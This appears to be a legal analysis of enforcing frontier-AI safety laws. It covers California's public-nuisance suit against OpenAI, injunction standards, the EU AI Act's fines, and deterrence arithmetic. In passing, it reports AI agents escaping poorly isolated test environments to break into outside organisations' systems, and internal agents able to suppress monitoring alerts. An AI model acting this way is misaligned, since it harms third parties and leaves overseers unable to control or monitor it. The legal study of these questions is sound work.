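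The public right is harder to identify. In *ConAgra*, the court held that the community had a shared interest in homes that didn't poison children, and compared housing to services such as water and electricity. Bonta could argue that people depend on safe computer networks in the same way. OpenAI could reply that its agents intruded on particular organisations, each of which can sue for its own losses. Dozens of affected organisations may not count as a considerable number of people, but Hugging Face, RubyGems and Wikimedia serve many more people.

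The lead paint case also differs because the paint stays on the wall and can poison the next child who lives there, whereas the Hugging Face attack is over. The state therefore has to define the nuisance to be abated as OpenAI's continuing practice of testing models unsafely. The incident on 20 September supports that definition. OpenAI paused training five days later but had resumed it by 1 October, according to the complaint. The company also reported in early October that some agents deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI would answer that it has strengthened its safeguards since July and that a court shouldn't manage its research.

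*ConAgra* also supports the state's argument about potential harm. The fund in that case was meant to prevent future poisoning, so it covered homes where no child had yet fallen ill. By that reasoning, a court could order OpenAI to isolate its tests before any agent has shut down a hospital. But the danger of lead was well established, and inspectors could find lead in a particular home. It is much less certain that an escaped agent would attack a hospital. To get an order before trial, Bonta would also have to meet the separate test for a preliminary injunction.

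OpenAI has a good argument that testing is valuable. Like other developers, it removes some safeguards to find out everything a model can do, and without such tests nobody would know before release how dangerous the model was. Bonta can accept this and still win, because he objects only to testing in a poorly isolated environment. The court should compare the harm with the cost of better isolation and monitoring, which would preserve most of the value of the tests. OpenAI would have a stronger case if isolation made some important tests impossible.

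Other courts have been less willing to extend nuisance law. Oklahoma's supreme court refused in 2021 to apply it to the marketing of opioids, warning that doing so could make manufacturers liable for almost any social problem. The same year, a California judge rejected a similar opioid case because the local governments hadn't shown that misleading marketing, rather than legitimate prescriptions, had caused the crisis. Causation is easier to show for attacks that OpenAI's own agents carried out.

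### Did California single out OpenAI?

Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the leading AI companies have recognised, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. This is partly true, since Reuters reports that other AI companies have also disclosed breakouts, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

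The objection that the state singled out OpenAI is a weak legal defense. An attorney general doesn't have to sue every violator at once, and a company generally has to show that the state chose it for an improper reason, such as punishing its speech. In *ConAgra*, the three paint companies were liable for the whole fund even though other companies had also sold lead paint. The objection could also help Bonta, because if every major lab had identified the problem, OpenAI would have more difficulty arguing that the attack was unforeseeable.

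An injunction against OpenAI would bind only OpenAI, so a competitor could keep running the same kind of test without the extra cost of securing it. SB 53 applies to all large frontier developers, and legislators could amend it to require them all to test securely. Until they do, the attorney general has to bring cases one company at a time, though a ruling against OpenAI would serve as a warning to the others.

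The suit could also discourage companies from being open. Bonta relies on OpenAI's own reports, its admission of more than 80 incidents and its research on how hard capable models are to supervise. On 16 September, the company had published a policy of disclosing incidents even when their significance is uncertain. A competitor might conclude that investigating and publishing less is safer. The state responds that OpenAI had kept about two thirds of the incidents from the public, and that misleading assurances are part of the case. A judge could reduce the problem by giving credit for prompt and complete disclosure, as the EPA does for reports that the law doesn't require.

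By early December 2026, it appeared that the court had not ruled and OpenAI had not filed a formal answer. Defendants in California often begin with a demurrer, which asks the judge to dismiss claims that would fail even if every alleged fact were true. If OpenAI files one, the judge will have to decide whether unsafe AI testing can legally be a public nuisance before hearing any evidence about what the company knew.

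## Emergency injunctions against imminent catastrophic harm

A suit like California's against OpenAI can take years to reach judgment. If the state fears that a model will help someone spread a disease next month, it needs an order before trial, from a judge who hasn't heard all the evidence and can't be sure who will win. Judges regularly issue such orders to stop demolitions or protect trade secrets, but rarely because an activity might cause a catastrophe.

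### The federal test

*Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (Roberts, 2008) restates the Supreme Court's four-part test for preliminary injunctions in federal court. Anyone seeking one must show that they are likely to win the case, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships favors them, and that the injunction serves the public interest. Harm is irreparable if money can't make up for it after the trial, and death is the clearest example.

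In *Winter*, environmental groups wanted the Navy to limit its use of sonar near whales and dolphins during exercises off southern California. The lower courts held that plaintiffs with a strong case needed to show only that irreparable harm was possible. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the Supreme Court, held that the harm must be likely. He added that the Navy would win even if harm was likely, because he thought training sailors to find enemy submarines mattered more than the harm to the animals. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, favoring a sliding scale under which a plaintiff with a very strong case can get an injunction on a lower likelihood of harm.

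It is hard to show that a catastrophe is "likely". An expert's estimate of a 5 percent chance that one model will cause mass deaths would alarm most people, but it wouldn't show that those deaths are likely. The state would do better to rely on smaller irreparable harms that it can show are likely, such as further break-ins to other organisations' systems, and to raise the risk of catastrophe when the judge weighs the hardships and the public interest.

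Roberts also deferred to senior officers' judgment of what their training required. That deference doesn't obviously extend to an AI company's judgment of its own model, though a developer with military contracts might argue that it does.

### California's presumption of public harm

State courts have their own tests. California judges normally weigh how likely the plaintiff is to win and how much harm each side would suffer before trial. The California Supreme Court made this test easier for governments to meet in a dispute over a waste dump. IT Corporation had a permit to bury waste from geothermal plants and pesticide users in Imperial County. The county asked for a preliminary injunction after a county official found that about 66 percent of the waste the company took in over two months came from other industries.

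Chief Justice Bird (1983), in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial*, upheld the injunction for a unanimous court. The zoning ordinance specifically provided for injunctions, and for such laws she set out these steps:

1. The government shows a reasonable probability that it will win at trial.
2. The judge then presumes that the potential harm to the public outweighs the potential harm to the defendant.
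3. The defendant can answer by showing that the order would do it grave or irreparable harm.
4. If it does, the judge compares the actual harms and the strength of the case, with no fixed weight for either.

Bird reasoned that legislators who ban an activity and authorise injunctions against it have already decided that it does significant public harm. A government relying on such a law therefore doesn't have to prove at the outset that harm is likely, although it would have to under *Winter*. IT lost a lot of revenue, but Bird didn't consider this grave harm because the company could keep burying the permitted waste. By the same reasoning, a developer that had to withdraw one model but could keep selling its others would struggle to rebut the presumption. A start-up with only one model would have a better chance.

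The presumption also covers orders to do something, such as install monitoring, according to the law firm Severson & Werson, although judges scrutinise these more closely than orders to stop.

A temporary restraining order requires more urgency than a preliminary injunction. In 1977, a district attorney sued the Synanon Foundation for running a private airport without a permit and asked for a restraining order before Synanon had a hearing. The trial judge refused because the state hadn't alleged or proved any injury that would happen before a hearing on notice, but a preliminary injunction followed (Justice Franson, *People v. Synanon Foundation, Inc.*, 1979). An attorney general who wants an AI model taken offline immediately would therefore have to explain what harm it might cause in the two or three weeks before a hearing.

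### If the AI statute authorises no injunction

Bird's presumption depends on a law that provides for injunctions, so it doesn't apply to a claim under SB 53 alone. The attorney general could try to invoke it by using a breach of SB 53 to support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which does provide for injunctions. A developer would answer that legislators never decided that violating an AI framework does the kind of harm that calls for an injunction, and that the Unfair Competition Law covers everything from encyclopedia sales to shoe advertising. The wording favors the state, but Bird's reason for the presumption is weaker when the legislature wrote a specific AI law and left injunctions out.

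Without the presumption, the state would have to show what harm the breach causes, which is hardest when the breach is a failure to disclose. In a 2023 case about a utility district that had skipped a preliminary environmental review, a California appeals court held that judges must consider the harm to informed decision-making. But the court declined to rule that such a violation is always or never enough for an injunction, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains. A judge following this approach might order a developer to publish a missing safety framework, but would want evidence of actual danger before stopping its model.

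The RAISE Act doesn't authorise injunctions either, but New York's attorney general could seek one under the Executive Law, which allows them against repeated or persistent illegal conduct. That law counts conduct as "repeated" if it affects more than one person, so a single public release of a model could qualify. The release would still have to break some law, for example by violating the company's own framework.

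### Posner's formula

The judge at this stage will sometimes be wrong, so the aim is to make the less costly mistake. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, expressed this as a formula. The judge should grant the injunction only if

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial. Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses the injunction, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it. Harm to the public is added to Hp if it would result from wrongly refusing the injunction, and to Hd if it would result from wrongly granting it.

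Solving for P gives P > Hd ÷ (Hp + Hd). If a wrongful refusal would do three times as much harm as a wrongful grant, the plaintiff needs more than a 25 percent chance of winning.

In that case, Hospital Products, a surgical stapler manufacturer close to bankruptcy, had cut off its American distributor, which got a preliminary injunction. The distributor's losses were irreparable mainly because Hospital Products could not have afforded to pay damages. Nearly any AI developer would also be unable to pay damages after a catastrophe.

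Posner presented the formula as a summary of the existing tests, not a new legal standard, and acknowledged that judges usually can't put numbers on the factors. Judge Luther Swygert dissented, objecting to reducing a complex body of law to simple mathematics. But even with invented numbers, the formula helps clarify what the two sides in an AI case would be arguing about.

### A worked example: a halted release

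Suppose a developer has promised in its framework to have an outside laboratory test the safeguards of any model that can help with pathogens. It plans to offer such a model on its own servers next Monday without the test. The attorney general sues and asks the judge to delay the release for four months, until an early trial. Assume that:

- The state has a 60 percent chance of winning (P), because the developer has a plausible argument that the promise didn't cover this model.
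- Four months' delay would cost the developer and its customers $200 million (Hd). All of this is irreparable, because California exempts public agencies from the bond that private plaintiffs must post to cover a wrongful injunction.
- Releasing the model now adds 1 percent to the chance of an attack that does $10 billion of harm. The expected harm of a wrongful refusal (Hp) is therefore $100 million.

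The left side of the formula is 0.6 × $100 million = $60 million, and the right side is 0.4 × $200 million = $80 million, so the judge should refuse the injunction. If the release added 2 percent instead, the left side would be $120 million and the judge should grant it.

The state's chance of winning depends on whether the developer broke the law, which is a separate question from how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe. A 1 percent chance of an attack doesn't give the state a 1 percent chance of winning. The table shows how the required chance of catastrophe changes with the strength of the state's case.

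| Chance that the state wins | Right side of the formula | Added chance of catastrophe needed for an injunction |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $140 million | 4.7% |
| 60% | $80 million | 1.3% |
| 90% | $20 million | 0.2% |

If the developer had never promised the test and had broken no other law, the state's chance of winning, P, would be close to zero, and the judge should refuse the injunction even if the chance of an attack were 20 percent. P depends on the chance of an attack when the law itself concerns danger. In a nuisance suit, or under SB 1047's ban on releases that pose an unreasonable risk, strong evidence of danger would also have raised P.

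The judge counts only the chance of catastrophe that the model adds. If a competitor already sells an equally capable and unguarded model, halting this one prevents much less harm. But if the developer planned to publish the weights, the judge would also have to count attacks in later years, because winning at trial could not recall copies already downloaded.

A narrower order can change the result. If the laboratory needs only half a month for the test, delaying the release that long costs $25 million, and the right side falls to $10 million. Assuming the test would expose the danger and the developer would fix it, the judge should grant this order if the release adds more than about 0.17 percent to the chance of an attack. *Winter* also supports narrowing the order. Roberts pointed out that the plaintiffs' claim was for an environmental study, so a court could have ordered the study without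 halting the sonar.

### When a tiny chance of disaster swamps the sum

If the feared catastrophe would do $100 trillion of harm instead of $10 billion, a state with a 60 percent chance of winning needs to show an added chance of catastrophe of only about 1 in 750,000. An added chance of 1 in 75 million would not be enough, but no expert can reliably tell the two apart.

*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), a law professor's article on the suits against the Large Hadron Collider, examines how expected-loss calculations break down when the possible loss is infinite. If the destruction of the Earth is an infinite loss, the expected loss is zero when the probability is zero, but infinite when the probability is one in a trillion. Physicists had written that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever", which could mean that the probability was zero or merely very small.

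Using finite numbers is hardly better, because the result can depend on guesses. In a book on catastrophes, Posner had estimated that an earlier collider on Long Island would produce a net loss of $100 million. He assumed $2.1 billion in benefits, $1.7 billion in costs and a one in a million chance, over ten years, of a loss he put at $500 trillion after discounting. Johnson replaced two of these guesses with others he considered just as defensible, $3 billion in benefits and a $180 trillion loss, and got a net benefit of $1.1 billion.

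Posner valued a life at only $50,000 for very small risks. Johnson used $5 million, a figure more common among economists, and put the loss of everyone alive at $30 quadrillion. Counting future generations until the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable raised the total to $3.87 septillion. But American injury law generally compensates only the suffering before death and the losses of surviving relatives, not death itself, so the loss from a painless end of the world might also be zero. The answer depends on the judge's initial moral assumption, which no expert witness can settle.

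Courts have good reasons to resist this arithmetic. Johnson warns that if a remote chance of an enormous loss were enough for an injunction, people with frivolous objections could halt any research too complex for a judge to follow. Developers could also use the same arithmetic in their defense. A developer could claim a one in a million chance that its model would prevent a $100 trillion pandemic, which would add $100 million to the expected cost of halting it.

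*Winter* requires a plaintiff to show that harm is likely, which excludes such claims before a court multiplies the probability of harm by its severity. But the requirement would also exclude some claims that deserve serious consideration. A 5 percent chance of harm isn't "likely", yet few people would board a plane with a 5 percent chance of crashing.

A federal appeals court took a different view in *Harris Stanley Coal & Land Co. v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway* (1946). A mining company in Kentucky was removing the coal pillars that held up a mountainside above a railway line. The trial judge refused an injunction because a landslide would have to coincide with a passing train to kill anyone. The appeals court reversed, writing that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

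The phrase is broader than the case supports. The trial judge had found it possible and even probable that the ground would slip, so the danger was well established and only the timing was unlikely. A model resembles the mine if it demonstrably gives expert help with pathogens and its safeguards demonstrably fail. It is clear how the model could kill people, even though nobody can predict when a murderer will use it. A claim that an untested model might escape and exterminate humanity is closer to the claim about black holes, because experts disagree about whether it could happen.

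### The suit against the Large Hadron Collider

In 2008, Luis Sancho and another plaintiff asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the US government from taking part in CERN's Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, until the government had studied the environmental impact. They feared the collider would create black holes that would swallow the planet. According to Johnson, Judge Helen Gillmor took the scientific dispute seriously, but she dismissed *Sancho v. Department of Energy* because the government's share in the project was too small for the environmental law to apply. In 2010, an appeals court upheld the dismissal, holding that speculative fear of future harm didn't entitle the plaintiffs to sue.

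As a result, no judge decided whether the collider was safe enough. An attorney general would get into court more easily, because the state can sue on the public's behalf without being at risk itself, and most of the leading developers are in California.

The plaintiffs' other difficulty is closer to the one under SB 53. Johnson points out that if an agency had set binding safety standards for accelerators, stopping a machine that violated them would have been easy. Without such standards, plaintiffs have to ask for an injunction against carelessness itself, which American courts seldom grant. In most injunction cases, the parties know what will happen and dispute whether it is legal, but when someone is careless, nobody knows whether an injury will ever happen. A developer's framework partly substitutes for binding standards, but only where the company has promised something specific.

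### Altered bacteria and the hydrogen bomb

Plaintiffs stopped an experiment in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985). The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had approved a University of California plan to spray potato plants with bacteria genetically altered to reduce frost damage. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld an injunction against the experiment because NIH hadn't properly considered whether the bacteria might spread. The court did so without finding that a disaster was likely. It lifted a broader ban on approving other experiments of this kind, and NIH could end the remaining injunction by doing an adequate assessment. The experiment went ahead in 1987.

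The 1985 bacteria case is probably the best model for an AI injunction. The judges enforced a duty to assess risks before an irreversible step, without having to decide how dangerous the bacteria were. A court could similarly order a developer to run a promised test before publishing a model's weights. The precedent is weaker now than it was in 1985, though. *Winter* requires plaintiffs to show that harm is likely, and in a 2010 case on genetically modified alfalfa, the Supreme Court ruled that courts can't presume a skipped environmental review justifies an injunction.

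In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government stopped a magazine from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The writer, Howard Morland, had pieced it together without access to secret documents. Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article wasn't a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner. He weighed the two possible mistakes much as Posner later would. Wrongly granting the injunction would seriously damage press freedom, but wrongly refusing it could contribute to a nuclear war that would leave press freedom worth little.

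Warren based his decision on a small chance of a vast loss, but he also had a statute that expressly authorised injunctions against disclosing nuclear weapons data. SB 53 has no similar provision. His order lasted about six months. While the magazine's appeal was pending, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter with much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. An injunction against releasing an AI model could become pointless in the same way if another developer published an equally capable one.

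### What "imminent" can mean

Early drafts of SB 1047 and the Michigan and Illinois bills left "imminent" undefined. The strictest reading requires the harm itself to be about to happen, which would rule out most AI cases.

Courts read "imminent" more broadly in hazardous waste law. The federal waste statute, RCRA, allows orders against waste that may present an "imminent and substantial endangerment". In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), the Supreme Court accepted that the threat must exist now, even if its effects may not be felt until later. A leaking drum qualifies even if the cancers it causes would take 20 years to appear. By that standard, a widely available model whose safeguards have failed poses an imminent danger before anyone has misused it.

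A danger can also be imminent because the last chance to prevent it is about to pass. This applies to publishing a model's weights, since no court order can recall them afterward. The bills' wording allows this reading because it refers to an imminent risk or threat, not to imminent deaths. A judge should still require evidence that the model is dangerous, or every planned release would count as an emergency.

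The table applies these ideas to the stages of a model's life.

| Stage | What could make the danger imminent | Order most likely to help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training | Agents can reach the internet, or thieves can reach the weights | Cut outside access, or pause and keep a saved copy | The state rarely knows what is happening |
| In internal use | The model can switch off monitoring or change company systems | Limit its permissions and require human approval | The court has to supervise technical work |
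| On the developer's servers | The model gives dangerous help and its safeguards fail | Block the dangerous uses, restrict access or withdraw the model | Customers lose a service they rely on |
| About to be published for download | A fixed release date and test results that show danger | Delay the release until the model passes a named test | The order is useless if it comes a day late |
| Already published | People are misusing copies | Stop the developer from hosting or updating it | Copies remain elsewhere |

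A model in training can do little harm if it can't reach anything outside its training environment, so the state would have to explain how it could cause harm. In the state's suit against OpenAI, the California Attorney General quotes current and former employees who see "a meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term". Their statements support a general sense of urgency, but a judge asked to pause a particular training run would want evidence about that run. The July attack on Hugging Face is better evidence because it shows what OpenAI's agents did when their isolation failed.

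Pausing is also fairly easy to reverse, because the developer can save the partly trained model and resume later. The main drawbacks are idle chips and lost time against competitors. Deletion can't be undone, so it is a poor choice for an order that may turn out to be a mistake.

The order should be specific enough for the company to know what would put it in contempt. "Make the model safe" is too vague, but "do not give agents in training access to the internet" is clear. The orders for monitoring and secure testing environments that Bonta seeks against OpenAI would need to be similarly specific.

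### Judging technical evidence in days

In California, if a judge grants a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, the hearing on a preliminary injunction must normally follow within 15 days, or 22 with good cause. Federal judges can hold a hearing as soon as 10 days after the defendant receives notice, according to Johnson. More complicated requests take longer. In *IT Corp.*, the judge needed nine days of hearings over three months, although that dispute was about which kinds of waste a permit covered.

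Judges normally rely on experts, and federal judges consider, among other things, whether an expert's theory is testable and whether other scientists accept it. Johnson found these criteria nearly useless for the collider, because only the end of the world could have proved the critics right and the scientists whose acceptance mattered wanted to run the machine. AI is easier to assess in one respect, because an outside laboratory can test within days whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen. Getting such help is strong evidence of danger, though failing to get it might only mean that the testers prompted the model badly.

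Johnson proposed that judges who can't resolve a dispute on the science look at the people and organisations behind the safety claims. The table applies his four questions to the collider and to an AI developer.

| Question | The collider | An AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the underlying theory new or changing? | Since 1999, physicists had abandoned two safety arguments in turn | Have the company's earlier safeguards failed? |
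| Could the work contain mistakes? | Few people could follow the main safety paper | Can outsiders repeat the tests? |
| Did the group discourage doubts? | CERN's future depended on the collider | What happened to employees who raised concerns? |
| Were the assessors biased? | Every major safety paper had an author with ties to the laboratories | Who chose and paid the evaluators? |

Judges are good at such questions, which are like the ones they ask about any witness. But the answers mainly help a court decide how far to trust a company's reassurances, and are weak evidence of how dangerous its model is. Nearly every developer's internal assessment would look biased, so if bias were enough for an injunction, the state could stop almost any release. The state should also have to produce some direct evidence of danger.

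Some of that evidence may come from the company. The Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and said that capable agents could now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". Those statements would make it awkward for OpenAI to argue in court that such attacks were speculative.

A judge can also avoid some of the scientific questions by first deciding whether the company broke a promise, such as a commitment to run a particular test. The judge might be able to settle that in an afternoon from witness testimony and logs. If the danger remains unclear, the judge can appoint a neutral expert to test the model and issue a temporary order that keeps things as they are in the meantime. A neutral expert may be hard to find, since many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them or for their competitors.

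### The free speech objection

A court order that stops speech before publication is called a prior restraint. The First Amendment places a heavy burden on the government to justify one. The government failed to meet that burden in 1971, when the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In *Progressive*, a rare exception, the government did obtain an order, but it lasted only until the information appeared elsewhere.

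The First Amendment objection is strongest if a court forbids a developer to publish a research paper, and weaker if the court tells the company to keep its agents off the internet, because breaking into someone's computers isn't speech. An order against publishing model weights falls in between. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003), the California Supreme Court held that computer code is speech. It also held that the First Amendment didn't bar a preliminary injunction against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, provided trade secret law justified the order, because the aim was to protect property rather than suppress a message. A lower court later overturned the injunction because the program had already spread across the internet.

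The state could argue that an order to delay a dangerous model likewise targets what the weights do. Unlike source code, weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads to learn the developer's opinions. The developer would answer that publishing the weights lets other researchers study and improve the model, and that the state wants to stop the release because of the information the model would give people. It is still unclear whether weights are speech and how far the First Amendment protects a model's answers.

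A developer might also argue that "imminent" should have the strict meaning it has in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), which protects advocacy of violence unless the speaker intends to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. But instructions for making a weapon aren't advocacy. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed the families of three murder victims to sue the publisher of the contract-killing manual that the murderer had followed. That suit came after the deaths and sought damages, so it gives less support to an order blocking publication in advance.

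A judge can reduce the constitutional problem by ordering a short delay for a specified test while leaving the developer free to describe the model, publish its research and criticise the lawsuit.

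## How large a penalty cap must be to deter

The table compares the caps in the American laws and bills with the main alternative, the turnover-based fine in the European Union's AI Act.

| Law | Highest penalty | Basis | Repeat violations | Order to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Fixed sum | Same cap | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million | Fixed sum | $3 million each | None |
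| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | $1 million | Fixed sum | $3 million each | None in the penalty clause |
| RAISE Act as first signed, since replaced | $10 million | Fixed sum | $30 million each | Injunction |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed | 10% of the cost of training compute | Training cost | 30% each | Injunction |
| Michigan's HB 4668, not passed | $1 million per violation | Fixed sum | Same cap | Injunction |
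| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | Fixed sum | Same cap, but $6,000 for disobeying an injunction | Injunction |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Turnover | No separate rule | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

Only the European cap grows with a company's revenue. In New York, revenue determines only whether a company can owe a penalty. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the 2026 amendment replaced a test based on computing power with the $500 million revenue threshold.

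Readers looking up New York's caps may still find the earlier ones, for example in Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422 (Violations)* (2026), a page in a free legal database.

### Fines under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to document them, and those with the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine companies that don't comply. *Article 101* of the act lists four grounds for a fine: breaking the act's rules for these models, failing to answer a request for information or answering it misleadingly, ignoring a measure the Commission has requested, and refusing access to a model the Commission wants to evaluate. The company must have acted intentionally or negligently. SB 53 requires neither intent nor negligence to penalize a company for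 filing a report late or failing to follow its own safety framework.

The maximum fine under Article 101 is €15 million for companies with turnover up to €500 million, and 3 percent of turnover for larger ones. The €15 million maximum could exceed a small company's entire yearly sales, although the Commission must keep each fine proportionate.

When setting a fine, the Commission considers the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, along with any commitments the company has made, for example under a code of practice. Because duration is a separate factor, the Commission can fine a company more for a report 40 days late than for one a day late, without deciding whether the delay is one violation or 40. The cap is also not set per violation, so the number of violations matters much less than in California's suit against OpenAI.

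An American attorney general must persuade a court before a company owes anything, but the European Commission decides on the fine itself, after sending the company its preliminary findings and allowing at least 21 days for a reply. The company can then go to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) normally gives the Commission five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts the period, up to a total of ten years.

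Failure to answer information requests may be the ground for fines that matters most in practice. In Europe, a company can be fined as much for this as for breaking a safety rule. SB 53 has no penalty for resisting an investigation, which Bonta accuses OpenAI of doing.

### Keeping a model off the European market

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a company to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses can be liable for the 3 percent fine, even though the article uses the word "request". A company can also offer to fix the problem, and the Commission can make the offer binding.

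In an emergency, an implementing regulation in force since August lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects, and the Commission must find, on first examination, that the company has broken the act. The test for a preliminary injunction also requires both danger and a probable violation, but the Commission can act without first going to a judge, which could save days when a company is about to publish a model's weights.

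Withdrawing a product from the European market does little about a model that isn't on that market, as was the case in many of the 2026 incidents. The Hugging Face attack, for example, came from an internal test. The act also exempts some research. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, people familiar with the matter think the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. No court has ruled on that reading.

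### What the Commission has done so far

By early December 2026, the European Commission had sent questions but imposed no fines. Its account, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, describes informal compliance talks as the "first tool of choice", with the new powers in reserve.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. One set of questions concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

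By mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was calling the escapes at AI companies the first test of the rules. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported that the questions also covered how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. It also described an open letter in which three policy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to go beyond questions if necessary,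 up to fines and removal from the market.

Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. It is uncertain whether the Commission would use them against American companies, since President Trump has accused the EU of targeting US firms with its technology laws.

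### Harm divided by the chance of detection

Economists have a simple rule for how large a fine should be, which Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, set out as follows:

Fine = harm ÷ chance of detection

If the state catches one violator in four, the fine must be four times the harm. Violators then expect to pay an amount equal to the harm, so they break the law only if they would gain more than that. This rule is often associated with the economist Gary Becker, whose 1968 article revived the study of enforcement, but Polinsky and Shavell trace it to Jeremy Bentham in 1789.

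In the earlier example of the skipped pathogen test, the expected harm was $20 million and the company gained about $2 million, mostly by launching early. With a 25 percent chance of detection, the fine should be $80 million, since a quarter of $80 million is $20 million. With a 10 percent chance, it should be $200 million. The fine should also cover the state's cost of imposing it, so a suit that costs $2 million to bring raises the $80 million fine to $82 million.

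A legislature might object that companies should not be free to skip a safety test, even when skipping it is worthwhile. In that case the fine only has to make the violation unprofitable, so it can be based on the company's gain instead of the harm. At a 25 percent chance of detection, any fine above $8 million would be enough.

The next table shows how likely detection must be for each cap to reach these two targets. It assumes a developer with $20 billion of revenue and $1 billion of training compute, and a judge or official who imposes the maximum penalty.

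| Cap | Maximum | Detection needed to match the harm ($20 million) | Detection needed to cancel the gain ($2 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, or a first violation in New York or Illinois | $1 million | Impossible | Impossible |
| Later violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | Impossible | 67% |
| RAISE Act as first signed, first violation | $10 million | Impossible | 20% |
| SB 1047, first violation | $100 million | 20% | 2% |
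| EU AI Act | $600 million | 3.3% | 0.3% |

SB 53's cap would not deter this violation even if the state caught every violator, because $1 million is less than the company gained. The cap would deter violations with smaller gains. If the state catches one violator in four, a $1 million penalty outweighs any gain below $250,000, which probably covers most late reports but few violations that avoid delaying a launch. The last two rows slightly overstate how well their laws would deter this violation. SB 1047's penalty required harm or an imminent risk, and the Commission would have to show that skipping the test broke the AI Act and not only a promise.

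A higher chance of detection can compensate for a low cap. If Illinois's yearly audits raise the chance of catching a violation from 10 to 50 percent, they deter as much as a penalty five times larger would. Without audits, the chance may be low. Companies hide things, and Virkkunen told ECO that AI companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

Court errors weaken deterrence too. Suppose judges wrongly clear 20 percent of the violators who come before them and wrongly penalise 10 percent of compliant companies that came under the same scrutiny. Together, these errors shrink the difference in expected fines between breaking the rule and following it by 30 percent, so the $80 million fine would have to rise to about $114 million. Both errors seem likely when a case depends on what a company meant by a vague sentence in its framework.

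Becker argued that if a state can choose how much to spend on detection, it saves money by setting the highest possible fine and catching fewer violators. An $800 million fine with a 2.5 percent chance of detection deters as much, in theory, as an $80 million fine with a 25 percent chance. This approach works poorly for frontier AI, because investigators who find violations also find dangerous models, and a state that rarely investigates will miss both.

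Polinsky and Shavell give another reason not to set every fine at the maximum. People often choose between a smaller and a larger offense, so the larger one should carry a larger fine. A developer that has missed a reporting deadline can still choose between reporting late and hiding the incident. If the cap is so low that either choice could bring a $1 million fine, the developer has little financial reason to come forward. A higher cap lets a judge impose a fine of $50,000 for reporting late and $20 million for hiding the incident.

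### When the harm exceeds everything the company owns

Raising the cap stops adding deterrence once the cap exceeds what the company can pay. Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company that can lose no more than its assets has no more financial reason to prevent harm worth ten times those assets than harm equal to them, so it spends too little on prevention.

Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion and its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. A safeguard that removes the risk costs $200 million, so society gains an expected $800 million if the developer buys it. But the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $50 million. If it considers only money, it won't spend $200 million to avoid that loss, even if the law makes it liable for the full $1 trillion.

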